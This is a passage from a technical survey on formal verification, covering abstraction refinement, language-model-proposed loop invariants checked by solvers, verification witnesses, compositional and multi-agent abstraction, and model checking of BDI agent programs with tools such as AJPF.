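| Intel's TDX module | 836 | 7% | 0% | CPAchecker, 7% |

On the Linux drivers, the two CEGAR tools scored about twice Symbiotic's 30%. But the best tool, Mopsa, is an abstract interpreter, so drivers seem to suit abstraction with or without refinement. Every tool failed almost completely on the TDX module, industrial code that isolates virtual machines on Intel processors.

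### Where refinement stalls

Loops cause trouble when each refinement produces another special case, as with b ≥ 99 and b ≥ 98 for the delivery robot. *Not All Invariants Are Equal* (Pinto, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a program that divides by repeated doubling. The variable a starts at 1, b starts at y, and both double together, so a × y = b always holds. UAutomizer instead produced an invariant with 18 cases, including "a = 4 and b = 4y" and "a = 16 and b = 16y", and needed 214 seconds. A small language model proposed a × y = b, which cut the time to 5.4 seconds, including the model's running time.

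The shorter formula is non-linear because it multiplies two variables. No algorithm can decide every such formula over the whole numbers. UAutomizer's 18 cases avoid this problem because each multiplies y by a constant.

Data on the heap, the memory a program allocates while it runs, are hard to handle for a different reason. A linked list can have any number of cells, but an ordinary predicate mentions only a fixed number of variables. SLAM's developers report that it cannot prove properties that depend on invariants of such structures. PredatorHP, which specializes in linked lists, scored 92% on them, and CPAchecker also has a dedicated heap analysis.

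Concurrent programs run several threads, or sequences of steps, at the same time. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, and a bug may appear in only one of them. SLAM handles only sequential programs. Deagle, the best tool in this category, is a bounded model checker designed for threads.

### Predicates and invariants from language models

Researchers have begun to ask language models for useful formulas, which a solver then checks. In *Enhancing Word-Level Property Directed Reachability with LLM-Driven Semantic Guidance* (2026), a language model reads a hardware design and writes candidate predicates, such as y = x + 2. The model checker can then use these predicates to generalize from one problematic state to many.

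Proposing a predicate adds a way to group states, without asserting that the predicate is true. Any such grouping gives an over-approximation, so a useless predicate makes the abstract model larger and the check slower but cannot cause a false proof.

A proposed invariant is a claim about the program, so the tool has to prove it. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sends the verifier two queries at the same time. One checks whether the proposal holds in every run, and the other checks whether the desired property holds if the proposal does. The tool reports a proof only if both answers are yes.

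Suppose a model proposes b > d for the robot. The first query fails because a real run reaches (50, 50). The second succeeds because a robot with b > d cannot have an empty battery away from the charger. The result is "unknown", and the only harm is lost time. If the property fails even under the assumption, the program has a real bug, since an assumption can only remove runs. Quokka also rejects proposals that would change a variable, such as x = 3 in place of the test x == 3, because inserting one would alter the program.

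Wei and colleagues tested nine models on 866 SV-COMP programs, with UAutomizer as the verifier. With a limit of 60 seconds, invariants proposed by GPT-5.2 let UAutomizer solve 21 programs that it could not solve alone, but with 500 seconds the gain was only one. Of the 50 proposals they examined that led to timeouts, only seven were false, while 19 merely repeated the property to be proved and nine were trivial. The main weakness was that true proposals did not help enough. Stronger models did better. UAutomizer confirmed 342 invariants from Llama-3.1-8B and 710 from GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken.

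The gains are larger on loops whose branches behave differently, like the robot's OUT and HOME rules. *Compositional Loop Invariant Inference for Multiphase Programs via Structured Neurosymbolic Reasoning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that has a language model propose a separate formula for each branch. If the solver rejects the combination, its counterexample satisfies the condition of exactly one branch, so the tool repairs only that branch's formula. It solved 35 of 54 such programs, compared with 29 for the best other tool based on language models and 22 for the best traditional one.

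These methods do not need a cloud model, which matters to companies that cannot send their code elsewhere. In *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026) ran open-weight models on a single local machine and checked each proposal with ESBMC, a verifier for C. Their best configuration solved 431 of 499 problems. A symbolic search solved 75 problems before the tool used a language model.

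### Verification witnesses

A solver's check protects against bad proposals only if the verifier is correct, and verifiers have bugs. In SV-COMP 2026, UAutomizer gave three wrong proofs and seven false alarms, while CPAchecker gave no wrong proofs and four false alarms. The tool iekke gave 22 wrong proofs on concurrent programs, a category in which it came third.

A verification witness is a machine-readable record that a verifier produces with its answer. A violation witness describes a path to the bug, and a correctness witness typically lists invariants. A second tool, called a validator, uses the witness to independently confirm or refute the answer. For the robot, the witness could be just b ≥ d. The validator would only have to confirm that this formula is an inductive invariant and excludes the stranded states, without having to discover it.

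SV-COMP awards points for many types of proof only if a validator confirms its witness. In 2026 the organizers cut the time limit for checking a correctness witness from 15 minutes to five, to encourage witnesses that are much easier to check than the original problem. UAutomizer received no points for 736 correct answers because no validator confirmed the required witnesses.

Validators also make mistakes. Used as a validator, UAutomizer correctly judged 74,061 correctness witnesses and wrongly confirmed 11. Goblint judged 52,863 without a recorded error. Beyer and Strejček caution that these counts are not fully objective, because a vote among the validators often decides which witnesses are right.

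In 2026 the competition supported no format for correctness witnesses of memory safety, or of programs in its array, floating-point and heap categories. Where a format exists, a correctness witness is a certificate in the sense of a proof that another program can check, rather than approval by an authority. For a driver, the validator would use the same handwritten stubs as the verifier, so neither tool would detect a stub that misrepresented Windows.

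## Can a system be abstracted one module or one agent at a time?

Three abstract states were enough to prove that a single delivery robot never gets stranded. Two of these robots in one building have about 104 million joint states, but a tool that abstracts each robot separately and then combines the results never has to build them. It searches at most 3 × 3 = 9 joint abstract states. For ten robots, the maximum is 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

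The same approach works for any system made of modules, which are parts with their own variables and a limited interface to the rest. Agents fit this description because each has its own beliefs and affects the others only through its actions and messages. Each added module still multiplies the number of combined states, but by a much smaller factor after abstraction. If each small abstraction is an over-approximation of its module, the combination is an over-approximation of the whole system. A proof that the combination is safe therefore also holds for the original system, although this method produces more false alarms.

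### A car that drives through a red light

Clarke and colleagues illustrate this drawback with a car and a traffic light. At each step, the light either keeps its colour or changes from red to green, green to yellow, or yellow to red. If the light is green, the car may drive or stop in the next step. Otherwise it stops. At the start, the light is red and the car is stopped. The property to prove is that the system never reaches the state "red and driving".

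The real system satisfies the property because the car drives only if the light was green one step earlier, and a green light can only stay green or turn yellow.

Suppose a tool merges green and yellow into one abstract colour, "go". If it composes the car and the light before merging the colours, the property still holds. The abstract system can step from "go" to "red and driving" only if the real system has a matching step. It has none, because a green light cannot turn red and a car facing a yellow light cannot drive.

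If the tool instead merges the colours before composing, "red and driving" becomes reachable. The abstract light can change from "go" to red, because yellow turns red. The abstract car can drive after "go", because it may drive after green. The combined model allows both in the same step, even though the light's change requires yellow and the car's move requires green.

The cause is a simple fact of logic. Here the transition relation R is a conjunction R₁ ∧ … ∧ Rₙ, with one part for each variable. Abstracting the parts separately gives

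(R₁)ₕ ∧ … ∧ (Rₙ)ₕ,

where the subscript h means that the tool has applied the grouping h to that part. Each part then needs only some real step that fits it, and different parts may rely on different steps. If one state satisfies both A and B, then some state satisfies A and some state satisfies B, but the reverse does not follow.

Abstracting after composing avoids these false alarms, but it usually takes too much computation because the tool must first build the joint transition relation, which abstraction was meant to avoid. Clarke and colleagues therefore aim for an approximation between the two. In this example, refinement could also remove the false alarms by separating green from yellow again. In a larger system, the tool would have to work out which module's abstraction to refine, preferably without building the whole system.

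### Finding the module at fault

Replaying a counterexample on each module separately can succeed even when no real run matches it, as the car and the light show. On one abstract path, the light is red, go, go and red, and the car drives only in the last state. The light alone can follow this path as red, green, yellow, red. The car alone can follow it if the light is green in the third state. Both replays succeed, but no real run matches the path, because the third colour is yellow in the light's replay and green in the car's.

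*Automated Compositional Abstraction Refinement for Concurrent C Programs* (Chaki, Ouaknine and colleagues, 2003) avoids this problem by keeping the communication between modules exact. Its tool, MAGIC, merges states but keeps all messages distinct. The programs share no variables and interact only through messages, and a program waits to exchange a message until its partners are ready.

A trace is the sequence of messages in a run. For programs of this kind, the combined system can produce a trace exactly when each module can produce its own part of it, which keeps only the messages that involve that module. The tool can therefore test a counterexample one module at a time, and the work grows in proportion to the number of modules. If the counterexample is spurious, at least one module fails the test, and the tool refines only that module's abstraction.

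MAGIC abstracts each program twice. Predicate abstraction turns the C program Cᵢ into a finite model Pᵢ. The tool then merges states of Pᵢ that allow the same set of messages next, which gives a smaller model Aᵢ. If L(M) is the set of traces that M can produce, then

L(Cᵢ) ⊆ L(Pᵢ) ⊆ L(Aᵢ).

The loop runs as follows:

1. Combine the models Aᵢ and check them. If they produce no forbidden trace, the programs are safe.
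2. Otherwise, test the forbidden trace on each Pᵢ. If some Pᵢ cannot produce its part, split states of the corresponding Aᵢ and return to step 1.
3. If every Pᵢ can produce its part, test the trace on the C programs. If some Cᵢ cannot produce its part, add predicates to Pᵢ, adjust Aᵢ and return to step 1.
4. If every C program can produce its part, report the trace as a bug.

In step 2, the tool splits an abstract state according to where a particular message leads. It puts two real states in different groups if the message leads from them to different groups.

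Chaki and colleagues tested MAGIC on OpenSSL, widely used software for secure internet connections. They checked the opening "handshake" between a client and a server, each with about 350 lines of code. One property was that the client always starts the handshake. For ten properties of the client and server running together, adding the second abstraction to predicate abstraction made the final model 3 to 136 times smaller. The largest reduction was from 43,811 states to 323.

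All ten checks took longer, however. On the largest example, the number of states fell from 313,432 to 50,274, but the time rose from 57 minutes to 4.4 hours. MAGIC needed 3,723 rounds of refinement instead of 115, and it started the check from scratch each time. Chaki and colleagues expected better engineering to fix this. They also expected the savings in states to grow with the number of modules, but their concurrent examples had only two.

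### Assumptions about the other module

Another way to use modular structure is to check one module under an assumption about the other. Suppose a building's lift controller should admit only one robot at a time. A designer could prove that a robot never collides with another one in the lift, assuming that the controller works, and then prove separately that the controller works. This is assume-guarantee reasoning. For modules M₁ and M₂, an assumption A and a property P, its simplest rule is:

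- M₁ satisfies P in any surroundings that satisfy A.
- M₂ satisfies A.
- Therefore, M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P.

Finding a suitable assumption A is difficult. If A is too weak, M₁ may violate P under it, and if it is too strong, M₂ may not satisfy it. Engineers traditionally wrote such assumptions by hand. *Automated Assume-Guarantee Reasoning by Abstraction Refinement*, by Bobaru, Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou, instead uses an over-approximation of M₂ as A. M₂ then satisfies A automatically, so only the claim about M₁ needs checking. Their method, AGAR, keeps only the part of M₂'s behaviour that matters to M₁ or P.

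They illustrate it with a simple communication channel. The module Input repeats three actions: input, send, ack (for "acknowledge"). The module Output repeats send, output, ack. The modules perform send and ack together. The property requires inputs and outputs to alternate, starting with an input.

AGAR begins with the coarsest possible abstraction of Output, a single state in which send, output and ack are always possible. Under this assumption the check fails, because an output can occur before any input. The real Output has to begin with send, so the counterexample is spurious. AGAR splits the single state into two, one for the real state where output is possible and one for the other two real states. In the refined model, output can happen only after send, and the next action after a send must be output. The second check succeeds, and AGAR stops with a two-state assumption. A module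 with n states needs at most n refinements.

The main automatic alternative was a learning algorithm that guesses an assumption, checks both claims, and corrects the guess using counterexamples. On the channel, it needed four guesses, and its final assumption had four states. Bobaru and colleagues compared the two methods on models of a petrol station, a graphical user interface and two NASA systems. When they divided each model into parts of similar size, AGAR was faster in 14 of 21 cases, and it used less memory and found smaller assumptions in 16.

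How the designer divides the system can matter more than the choice of method. In the petrol station with five customers, M₂ had 3,447 states, while M₁ combined with the property had 134,456. AGAR finished in 279 seconds, but learning exceeded the limit of 30 minutes or one gigabyte of memory. In one version of the user interface, M₂ had 129,228 states, while M₁ combined with the property had 2,030. Learning finished in 676 seconds, but AGAR exceeded the limit.

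AGAR can also start with a smaller interface, containing only the shared actions that the property mentions, and add others when a false alarm shows that they matter. In the petrol station with five customers, this cut AGAR's time to 83 seconds and let learning finish in 189 seconds. The experiments do not compare either method with checking the whole system at once, a comparison that Bobaru and colleagues consider the ultimate test of any such technique.

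### May, must and undefined

Designers of systems of robots, bidders or negotiating programs may want to check more than safety. They may want to know whether a group of agents can achieve something whatever the others do, or whether an agent knows a certain fact. *Agent-based Refinement for Predicate Abstraction of Multi-Agent Systems*, by Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Michaliszyn, presents a refinement method for such questions that works on one agent at a time.

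In their models, each agent has local states, which record the values of its own variables, and a protocol, which lists the actions available to it in each local state. A global state consists of one local state for each agent. An agent's next local state can depend on everyone's actions. In an auction, for example, one bid changes the price for all bidders. An agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every reachable global state in which the agent has the same local state as it does now. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

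Each agent has its own list of predicates, which sort its local states into groups. Between these groups there are two kinds of transition:

- A may transition, the kind that ordinary CEGAR uses, needs only one local state in the first group with a step into the second.
- A must transition exists only if every local state in the first group has such a step.

Each group of local states also has two protocols. The may protocol contains the actions available in at least one of the states, and the must protocol contains those available in all of them.

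For the delivery robot, the group "docked" contains the 100 states with d = 0 and b from 1 to 100. CHARGE is available in all of them and always leads back to docked, so it gives both a may and a must transition. OUT gives only a may transition, because a docked robot with b = 1 does not have enough charge to leave.

To prove that a group of agents can achieve a goal, the method uses must transitions for the group's members, which include only what they can certainly do, and may transitions for everyone else, which include whatever they might do. To refute the claim, it swaps the two.

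This leads to a third truth value, "undefined". If a formula is true or false in the abstract model, it has the same value in the real system, so "false" is reliable here, unlike "unsafe" in ordinary predicate abstraction. If the formula can be proved neither true nor false in the abstract model, it is "undefined". Its value in the real system is then still unknown, and the abstraction needs to be refined.

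An agent that cannot tell two situations apart should have to use the same strategy in both. *Verifying Multi-Agent Systems by Model Checking Three-valued Abstractions* (Lomuscio and Michaliszyn, 2015) drops this requirement, as does the later refinement method. Checking time then grows only linearly with the size of the model and of the formula, but many formulas that would normally mean "the agents can ensure this" now mean only that they may be able to.

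Lomuscio and Michaliszyn also give a small example in which a claim is undefined for reasons unrelated to abstraction. Two agents each choose one of two actions at the same time, and a fact q becomes true if their choices match. Agent 1 cannot force a match, because agent 2 might choose the other action, and agent 2 cannot force a mismatch either. The claim that agent 1 can bring about q is therefore undefined even in the full model, and adding predicates would not change that.

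### Locating the cause of an undefined answer

When the answer is undefined, the refinement method of Belardinelli and colleagues looks for a failure pair, which is an abstract state c and a formula φ that is undefined in c even though the smaller formulas inside φ have definite values in all the relevant states. The undefined value must then come from how the abstraction treats φ at c.

An algorithm finds the pair by working from the undefined formula down to its subformulas. Suppose the formula is "p always holds". If p is undefined in the current state, the algorithm examines p there. Otherwise it looks for a state where "p holds after the next step" is undefined. If p is undefined in one of that state's successors, the algorithm moves to that successor and continues. If p is definite in every successor, it has found a failure pair, and the transitions out of that state are the cause.

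Every search ends at a basic fact, a claim about the next step, or a claim about what an agent knows. For a claim about the next step, the method picks an agent and looks for two of its real local states, l in the current group and l′ in the next, where the agent cannot step from l to l′. The statement that the agent starts in l and takes the step therefore contradicts the statement that it ends in l′. The method computes an interpolant of these two statements, as in ordinary CEGAR, and uses it as a new predicate. This predicate contains only that agent's variables, so the method adds it only to that agent's list.

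For a claim about knowledge, the abstraction may be too coarse because it merges two local states that the agent can tell apart. In that case, the new predicate separates them.

### An auction that has to end

Belardinelli and colleagues apply the method to an English auction, in which an auctioneer sells one item to several bidders. Bidder i has a budget mᵢ greater than 2. Every agent keeps a whole number lb, the latest bid, which starts at 0. In each round, a bidder whose budget allows it may bid or skip, and lb rises by 1 if anyone bids. When everyone skips, the auctioneer sells the item to the top bidder.

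They ask whether the bidders together have a strategy for buying the item at a price of 1 within two rounds, and whether it is common knowledge among the bidders that the auction will end.

The initial predicates come from the start state and the protocols. The auctioneer's are "sold", "there is no top bidder" and lb = 0, and bidder i's are lb = 0 and lb < mᵢ. Belardinelli and colleagues report that this abstraction is enough to answer yes to the question about buying at 1. One bidder bids in the first round, and everyone skips in the second.

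In the abstract model, whether the auction ends is undefined. A bidder's abstract states are "no bid yet", "below budget" and "budget reached". From "below budget", a further bid may lead to "budget reached" or leave the bidder in the same state. The abstract bidding can therefore go on forever, so the model does not prove that the auction ends. It does not refute this either, because neither transition is a must transition.

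The algorithm finds a failure pair in the state where the item is unsold, somebody has bid, and all bidders are below their budgets. The undefined formula is that the item will be sold in the next step. The fact "sold" has a definite value in every successor, so the undefined value comes from the transitions.

Take a bidder with a budget of 10. One of the abstract transitions leads from "below budget" to "budget reached". The method picks lb = 1 from the first group and lb′ = 10 from the second, where lb′ is the value after the step. A bid raises lb by only 1, so this jump is impossible. The proof adds up inequalities:

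- lb = 1 gives 0 ≤ 1 − lb.
- The bid, lb′ = lb + 1, gives 0 ≤ lb + 1 − lb′.
- Their sum is 0 ≤ 2 − lb′.
- lb′ = 10 gives 0 ≤ lb′ − 10.
- Adding this to the previous sum gives 0 ≤ −8, which is false.

The method obtains the interpolant by leaving out what lb′ = 10 contributed, which gives 0 ≤ 2 − lb′, or lb′ ≤ 2. The bidder's predicates are now lb = 0, lb ≤ 2 and lb < 10.

This is still not enough, so the method refines again. Refinement succeeds only when, for every bidder, the predicates distinguish every possible value of lb up to the budget. The abstract states of bidder i then correspond to the integers from 0 to mᵢ, and the model checker can confirm that the auction ends.

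In this example, the abstraction ends up listing the values it was meant to hide. A budget of 10 requires 11 local states, and a budget of 1,000 requires 1,001. The single predicate b ≥ d avoided a similar enumeration for the delivery robot. A person could prove that the auction ends for any budget by noting that every bid brings lb closer to a limit it cannot pass. That argument compares lb before and after a bid, whereas each predicate here describes a single state.

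The choice of l also matters. If the method picks lb = 8 instead of lb = 1, the same calculation gives lb′ ≤ 9. For whole numbers this is equivalent to lb′ < 10, which is already on the list, so the round adds nothing to it.

The printed example is also inconsistent. The auction is described as ending after a round without bids, but in the abstract model the auctioneer stays in the starting state for as long as nobody bids. If nobody ever bid, the model would never reach a sale, so the claim that the auction always ends holds only under the rules as described.

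Belardinelli and colleagues worked through the auction by hand and left an implementation for future work. They expected it to be difficult, because a tool would need good rules for choices such as whether to use lb = 1 or lb = 8. As with other forms of predicate abstraction, refinement may never stop when the system has infinitely many states.

The method also cannot refine basic facts that involve several agents. For example, whether two robots are at the same distance from the charger, d₁ = d₂, depends on both local states, so a predicate about one robot cannot express it. This restriction could matter a great deal for safety, because collisions involve two robots at once, although Belardinelli and colleagues did not expect it to matter in most cases. The restriction results from strict modularity. Clarke and colleagues' tool avoids it by putting both variables of a comparison such as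 x < y in one cluster.

### Strategies when agents cannot see everything

Checking becomes much harder when an agent is again required to act the same way in situations it cannot tell apart. According to *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023), the problem is then NP-hard or worse even for agents without memory, and undecidable for agents that remember everything they have observed. An abstraction must be very coarse to help, according to the same paper, but may then lose the facts and transitions that the answer depends on.

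*Towards the Verification of Strategic Properties in Multi-Agent Systems with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2021) presents an approximate procedure for the undecidable problem. The procedure searches for parts of the model in which it can decide part of the formula, then uses ordinary model checking to reach a result for the whole formula. Its worst-case complexity is in the same class as model checking for agents that can see everything.

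*Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (Belardinelli, Ferrando and colleagues, 2023) keeps the assumption that agents see everything and uses abstraction to check more expressive properties. Its logic lets a formula refer to individual strategies and assign them to agents. The researchers tested their tool on a scheduler that gives processes access to a resource. Without abstraction, the check took about an hour for three processes and exceeded a three-hour limit for four. With abstraction, it worked for nine. The model shrank from 2,817 states and 5.9 million transitions to 12 states and 123 may transitions, and the check took under 30 seconds.

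Building the nine-process abstraction took another 18 minutes, because the tool has to construct the full model before shrinking it. With ten processes, the full model no longer fitted in memory. An expert chose the grouping, which merges all states in which at least one process is waiting. The property was that two processes never hold the resource at once, whatever anyone does, which is in effect an ordinary safety property. The same abstraction gave a definite answer for 83% of 10,000 randomly generated formulas.

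### Tools that remove variables

*Practical Abstraction for Model Checking of Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga and Kim, 2023) presents a tool that removes user-chosen variables from each agent's description without building the full model. The tool first works out which values each of these variables could have at each point in an agent's program, then replaces every step that uses the variable with one copy for each possible value. The output is another readable model, which the user can give to an existing model checker such as UPPAAL.

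This approach has no refinement loop. Jamroga and Kim argue that abstractions found by refinement are typically hard to compute or do not shrink the model enough, and quite often both. They want a method that an expert on elections, for example, could use without training in formal verification.

The test case is a postal vote in which an authority sends out ballot packages and counts the returned votes. The property checked, which rules out ballot stuffing, is that there are never more counted votes than packages sent, or more packages than voters. With six voters and two candidates, the full model had 34 million states, and UPPAAL took 170 seconds to check it. Removing some of the voters' memory and some of the authority's records cut this to 207,000 states and under two seconds. With three candidates, abstraction raised the largest election that fitted in memory from five voters to eight.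 All the abstract models that fitted in memory gave a conclusive answer.

*Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim, Jamroga and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to systems with clocks and deadlines. Its example is an election inspired by Estonia's, in which people can vote by post, over the internet or at a polling station, and each method has its own time window. A coercer orders voters to abstain and punishes those who cannot show that they abstained. The property to check is that a voter can escape punishment only by abstaining.

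With four voters and three candidates, the best abstraction reduced the model from 79 million states to 400,000, and the checking time from about six minutes to five seconds. The full model ran out of memory at five voters. The best abstraction could handle seven, but only with a single candidate. In both voting studies, abstraction therefore made it possible to check models with two or three more voters. Models of this size are useful for finding flaws in a procedure but are far smaller than a real election.

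Another abstraction that Kim and colleagues tried saved no states. They explain that removing a variable helps only if the property does not depend on it and its value is largely independent of the remaining variables. A variable whose value follows from the others adds no states, so removing it saves none. They see no easy way to select suitable variables automatically and recommend asking an expert on the system. If the expert removes a variable that the property depends on, the check may fail with a spurious counterexample, and the user has to decide which variable to put back.

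## How are BDI agent programs verified, and what could abstraction refinement add?

Researchers wrote the auction and election models by hand for verification. A tool can check a BDI program more directly, because the program's plan rules are the code that the agent runs. But even a short BDI program can run in a huge number of ways, which makes it difficult to check.

### Counting the runs of a BDI program

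*On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) models a program as a tree of goals and plans. Each goal has j applicable plans, any of which can achieve it. Each plan has k subgoals that the agent must achieve in order, with one action before the first, between each pair and after the last. A plan at the bottom of the tree is a single action. If nothing fails, the number of ways to achieve a goal is the sum of the ways to carry out each of its plans, and the number of ways to carry out a plan is the product of the ways to achieve each of its subgoals. With j = k = 2, a program has 2 successful runs with one layer of goals, 2 × 2² = 8 with two layers, and 2 × 8² = 128 with three.

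Plans can also fail. Many BDI platforms then try another applicable plan for the same goal, and give up only when none is left. Suppose a goal has two plans, A and B, with one action each. It can succeed in four ways: A works, B works, A fails and then B works, or B fails and then A works. In general, if each of the two plans can succeed in s ways and fail in f ways, the goal can succeed in 2s + 2fs ways. The product fs makes the numbers explode:

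| Layers of goals | Successful runs without failure handling | Successful runs with failure handling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 128 | 6,332,669,231,104 |

The three-layer program contains only 62 actions. An ordinary loop-free program of 62 statements has at most about 7 billion paths, and usually far fewer.

Real programs are less regular than these trees, so Winikoff and Cranefield also examined a system that Daimler built to manage business processes. Its tree has 57 goals and allows 294,912 successful runs if nothing fails. With failure handling, the number is about 10¹² if each plan at the bottom has one action, and about 3 × 10²⁰ if each has four.

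Switching off failure handling would make the numbers small again, but the agent would be much less reliable. In a three-layer program with three plans per goal and three subgoals per plan, where each action fails 5% of the time, the agent fails to achieve its main goal in 72% of runs without failure handling and in 0.8% with it.

Winikoff and Cranefield conclude that testing a whole BDI system is not feasible. They set a strict standard, requiring tests to cover every path, because a plan may behave differently after an earlier plan has failed halfway and left its effects behind.

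A model checker does not have to follow every path, because it turns back whenever it reaches a state it has already seen. In the 62-action program, what can happen next depends only on which action comes next and whether, for each goal still open, the other plan has already failed. There are only 364 such states, and all 6.3 trillion successful runs pass through them. Beliefs can greatly increase the number of states. If every action leaves a belief behind, the agent's state records much of the run's history, so fewer runs reach the same state. The size of the search therefore depends heavily on which beliefs the checker tracks, and abstraction can reduce their number.

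### Running the interpreter inside a model checker

The main tool for checking BDI programs is Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), which Dennis and colleagues present in *Model checking agent programming languages*. BDI programs usually run on an interpreter, a program that reads the plan rules and carries out the reasoning cycle. AJPF includes a toolkit for writing these interpreters in Java and runs them on the virtual machine of Java PathFinder, a model checker for Java programs. At each choice, such as which agent acts next or what a sensor reports, the virtual machine saves the current state, follows one option, and later returns to try the others.

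AJPF generally evaluates the property after each complete reasoning cycle. Its property language combines "always" and "eventually" with statements about an agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and the action it has just taken. An engineer can therefore check the agent's reasons for an action as well as the action.

AJPF examines the code that will run, so nobody has to write a separate model and keep it faithful to the program. It is slow, because the virtual machine may have to execute many Java instructions for a single step of the agent. Dennis and colleagues compared AJPF with earlier work on two robots that clear rubbish from a 5 × 5 grid. The earlier work used hand-built rules to translate the program into the input language of SPIN, a widely used model checker. SPIN checked one property in 65 seconds and visited 333,413 states. AJPF took nine hours to check the same property, although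 it visited only 23,655 states. That is about 1.4 seconds per state, compared with 0.0002 seconds for SPIN.

AJPF visited fewer states partly because it ignores details that don't affect the agent's behaviour. It can leave out counters when comparing states, and it treats some blocks of Java code as a single step. These reductions remove details of the interpreter but do not merge states in which the agent has different beliefs.

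### Checking what the agent believes

An agent's behaviour also depends on its surroundings, which are harder to model than its code. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, avoid most of this problem by changing the property. Instead of checking G¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens", they propose checking G B¬bad, where B means "the agent believes". They paraphrase this as the agent never believes that something bad happens. The formula is slightly stricter than the paraphrase. If being stranded is the bad outcome, an agent with no belief about whether it is stranded satisfies the paraphrase but not the formula.

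Their reason is that a detailed model of the world depends on assumptions hidden in the model's code, where users of the proof may never notice them. A tool that checks only the choices an agent makes given its beliefs doesn't need such a model. Each time the agent acts, the tool tries every combination of perceptions and messages the agent might receive next. These combinations over-approximate the inputs the real world can produce.

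With arbitrary inputs, however, the delivery robot's sensors may report an empty battery while the robot is in the middle of a corridor, and it cannot avoid believing that it is stranded. Useful properties therefore tend to link an action to a belief, such as "whenever the robot moves away from the charger, it believes that b > d + 1". The condition of OUT guarantees this property whatever the sensors report.

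A robot can satisfy that property and still get stranded. Suppose the charge sensor sticks at 80 as the robot leaves the charger with a full battery. The robot drives out to d = 79, turns back, believes at d = 78 that it has charge to spare, and turns round again. It moves back and forth between these two positions until the battery is empty, still believing it has 80 units left. Ruling this out requires a further fact about the sensor, and proving that the robot always gets home also requires the fact that each step uses one unit of charge.

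Dennis and colleagues add such facts as explicit assumptions. In one of their examples, a rescue robot searches a 3 × 3 grid for a person buried in rubble. AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. The researchers then assumed that the robot sees a person exactly when both are in the same square, that its beliefs about its position are correct, and that the person stays still. From these assumptions and the AJPF result, a theorem prover derived that the robot will find the person. Without the last assumption, the proof fails because the person could keep moving to squares the robot is not in.

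The same division of labour works with proofs about physics. Loos and colleagues had used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with continuous motion, to prove that cars do not collide if they keep a certain safe distance. Dennis and colleagues wrote a cruise-control agent that also tries to reach the speed limit and follows British rules on overtaking. They used AJPF to prove that the agent accelerates only if it believes the distance is safe, and changes lane only if it believes doing so is safe, so the added goals do not make it break the rules that the physical proof relies on. The agent would still pass this check if the software that computes the safe distance ignored the driver's reaction time.

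A belief-level proof therefore leaves the sensors, the motors and the laws of motion to other specialists. Such a proof suits a program that replaces a human pilot or operator, because the main question is often whether the program makes the right decision given the information it has.

### Satellites that fly in formation

The most detailed run times come from satellites that have to take up positions in a formation. Each satellite has three thrusters, each with a spare fuel line, and a BDI agent decides when to request a route, follow it or switch fuel lines. A fifth agent leads four satellites by assigning positions to them. Dennis and colleagues checked each agent separately on a laptop from the early 2010s:

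| What AJPF checked | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One satellite, no faults | 33 | 10 s |
| One satellite, one thruster can break | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| One satellite, any of three thrusters can break | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| Leader, one formation | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| Leader, two formations | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

The property proved varies between rows. With one faulty thruster, AJPF proved that the satellite eventually believes it is in position, provided that routes and repairs work as expected. With three, it proved only that the satellite eventually believes either that it is in position or that a thruster is broken. The stronger property needs a separate assumption about each thruster, and with all three assumptions AJPF could not build the structure representing the property within a reasonable time.

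AJPF still found situations that the program did not handle, even though the team had already tested it in simulation and on physical models of satellites. In one, a thruster breaks after the agent has abandoned its manoeuvre. In another, a thruster that the agent has just repaired reports a fault again. The programmers added plans for both.

AJPF processed about one to seven states per second in these runs. At that speed, a program with a million states would take days or weeks to process.

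### Ways to shrink or speed up the search

Slicing removes the parts of a program that cannot affect the property. Suppose the delivery robot also has plans for greeting people, and no other plan uses the beliefs that these plans change. A slicer can delete the greeting plans before checking whether the robot gets stranded. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues published a slicing method for AgentSpeak in 2009, but AJPF did not yet include it when Dennis and colleagues wrote about the satellites. Slicing can only keep or remove a whole belief, and it does so before the search begins. Like localization, it would therefore not reduce the search over the robot's b and d.

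Another option is to use AJPF only to build the graph of states, then give this graph to a faster model checker. *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, by Dennis, Fisher and Webster, describes how AJPF can export the graph to SPIN or to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. Building the graph is the slowest part, so this may not save time on a single property, but an engineer checking ten properties has to build the graph only once. PRISM can also calculate probabilities, which AJPF cannot, such as how likely a robot is to drop a table leg while handing it to a person, given the error rates of its sensors.

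*CAN-verify*, a newer tool by Xu, Rivoalen and colleagues, does not use Java. It translates programs written in CAN, a language that extends AgentSpeak, into bigraphs, a mathematical notation for systems that change by rewriting graphs. A second program generates all the states, and PRISM checks the properties. Users can write simple requirements in a fixed form of English.

In one example, a drone analyses volcanic dust and takes photographs at the same time. Both tasks need the memory and the storage, but the dust task takes the memory first and the photo task takes the storage first. If each task takes its first resource before the other finishes, neither can continue. CAN-verify found that the mission can fail when the tasks run at the same time, but always succeeds when the drone performs them one after the other.

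Changing the notation does not prevent state explosion. Xu and colleagues also checked a robot that cleans and inspects a building. As they added floors, the time to build the model rose exponentially, from a couple of seconds to a couple of hours. The robot treats every floor the same way, so a good abstraction might need to distinguish only the current floor from the others.

### Predicates from plan conditions

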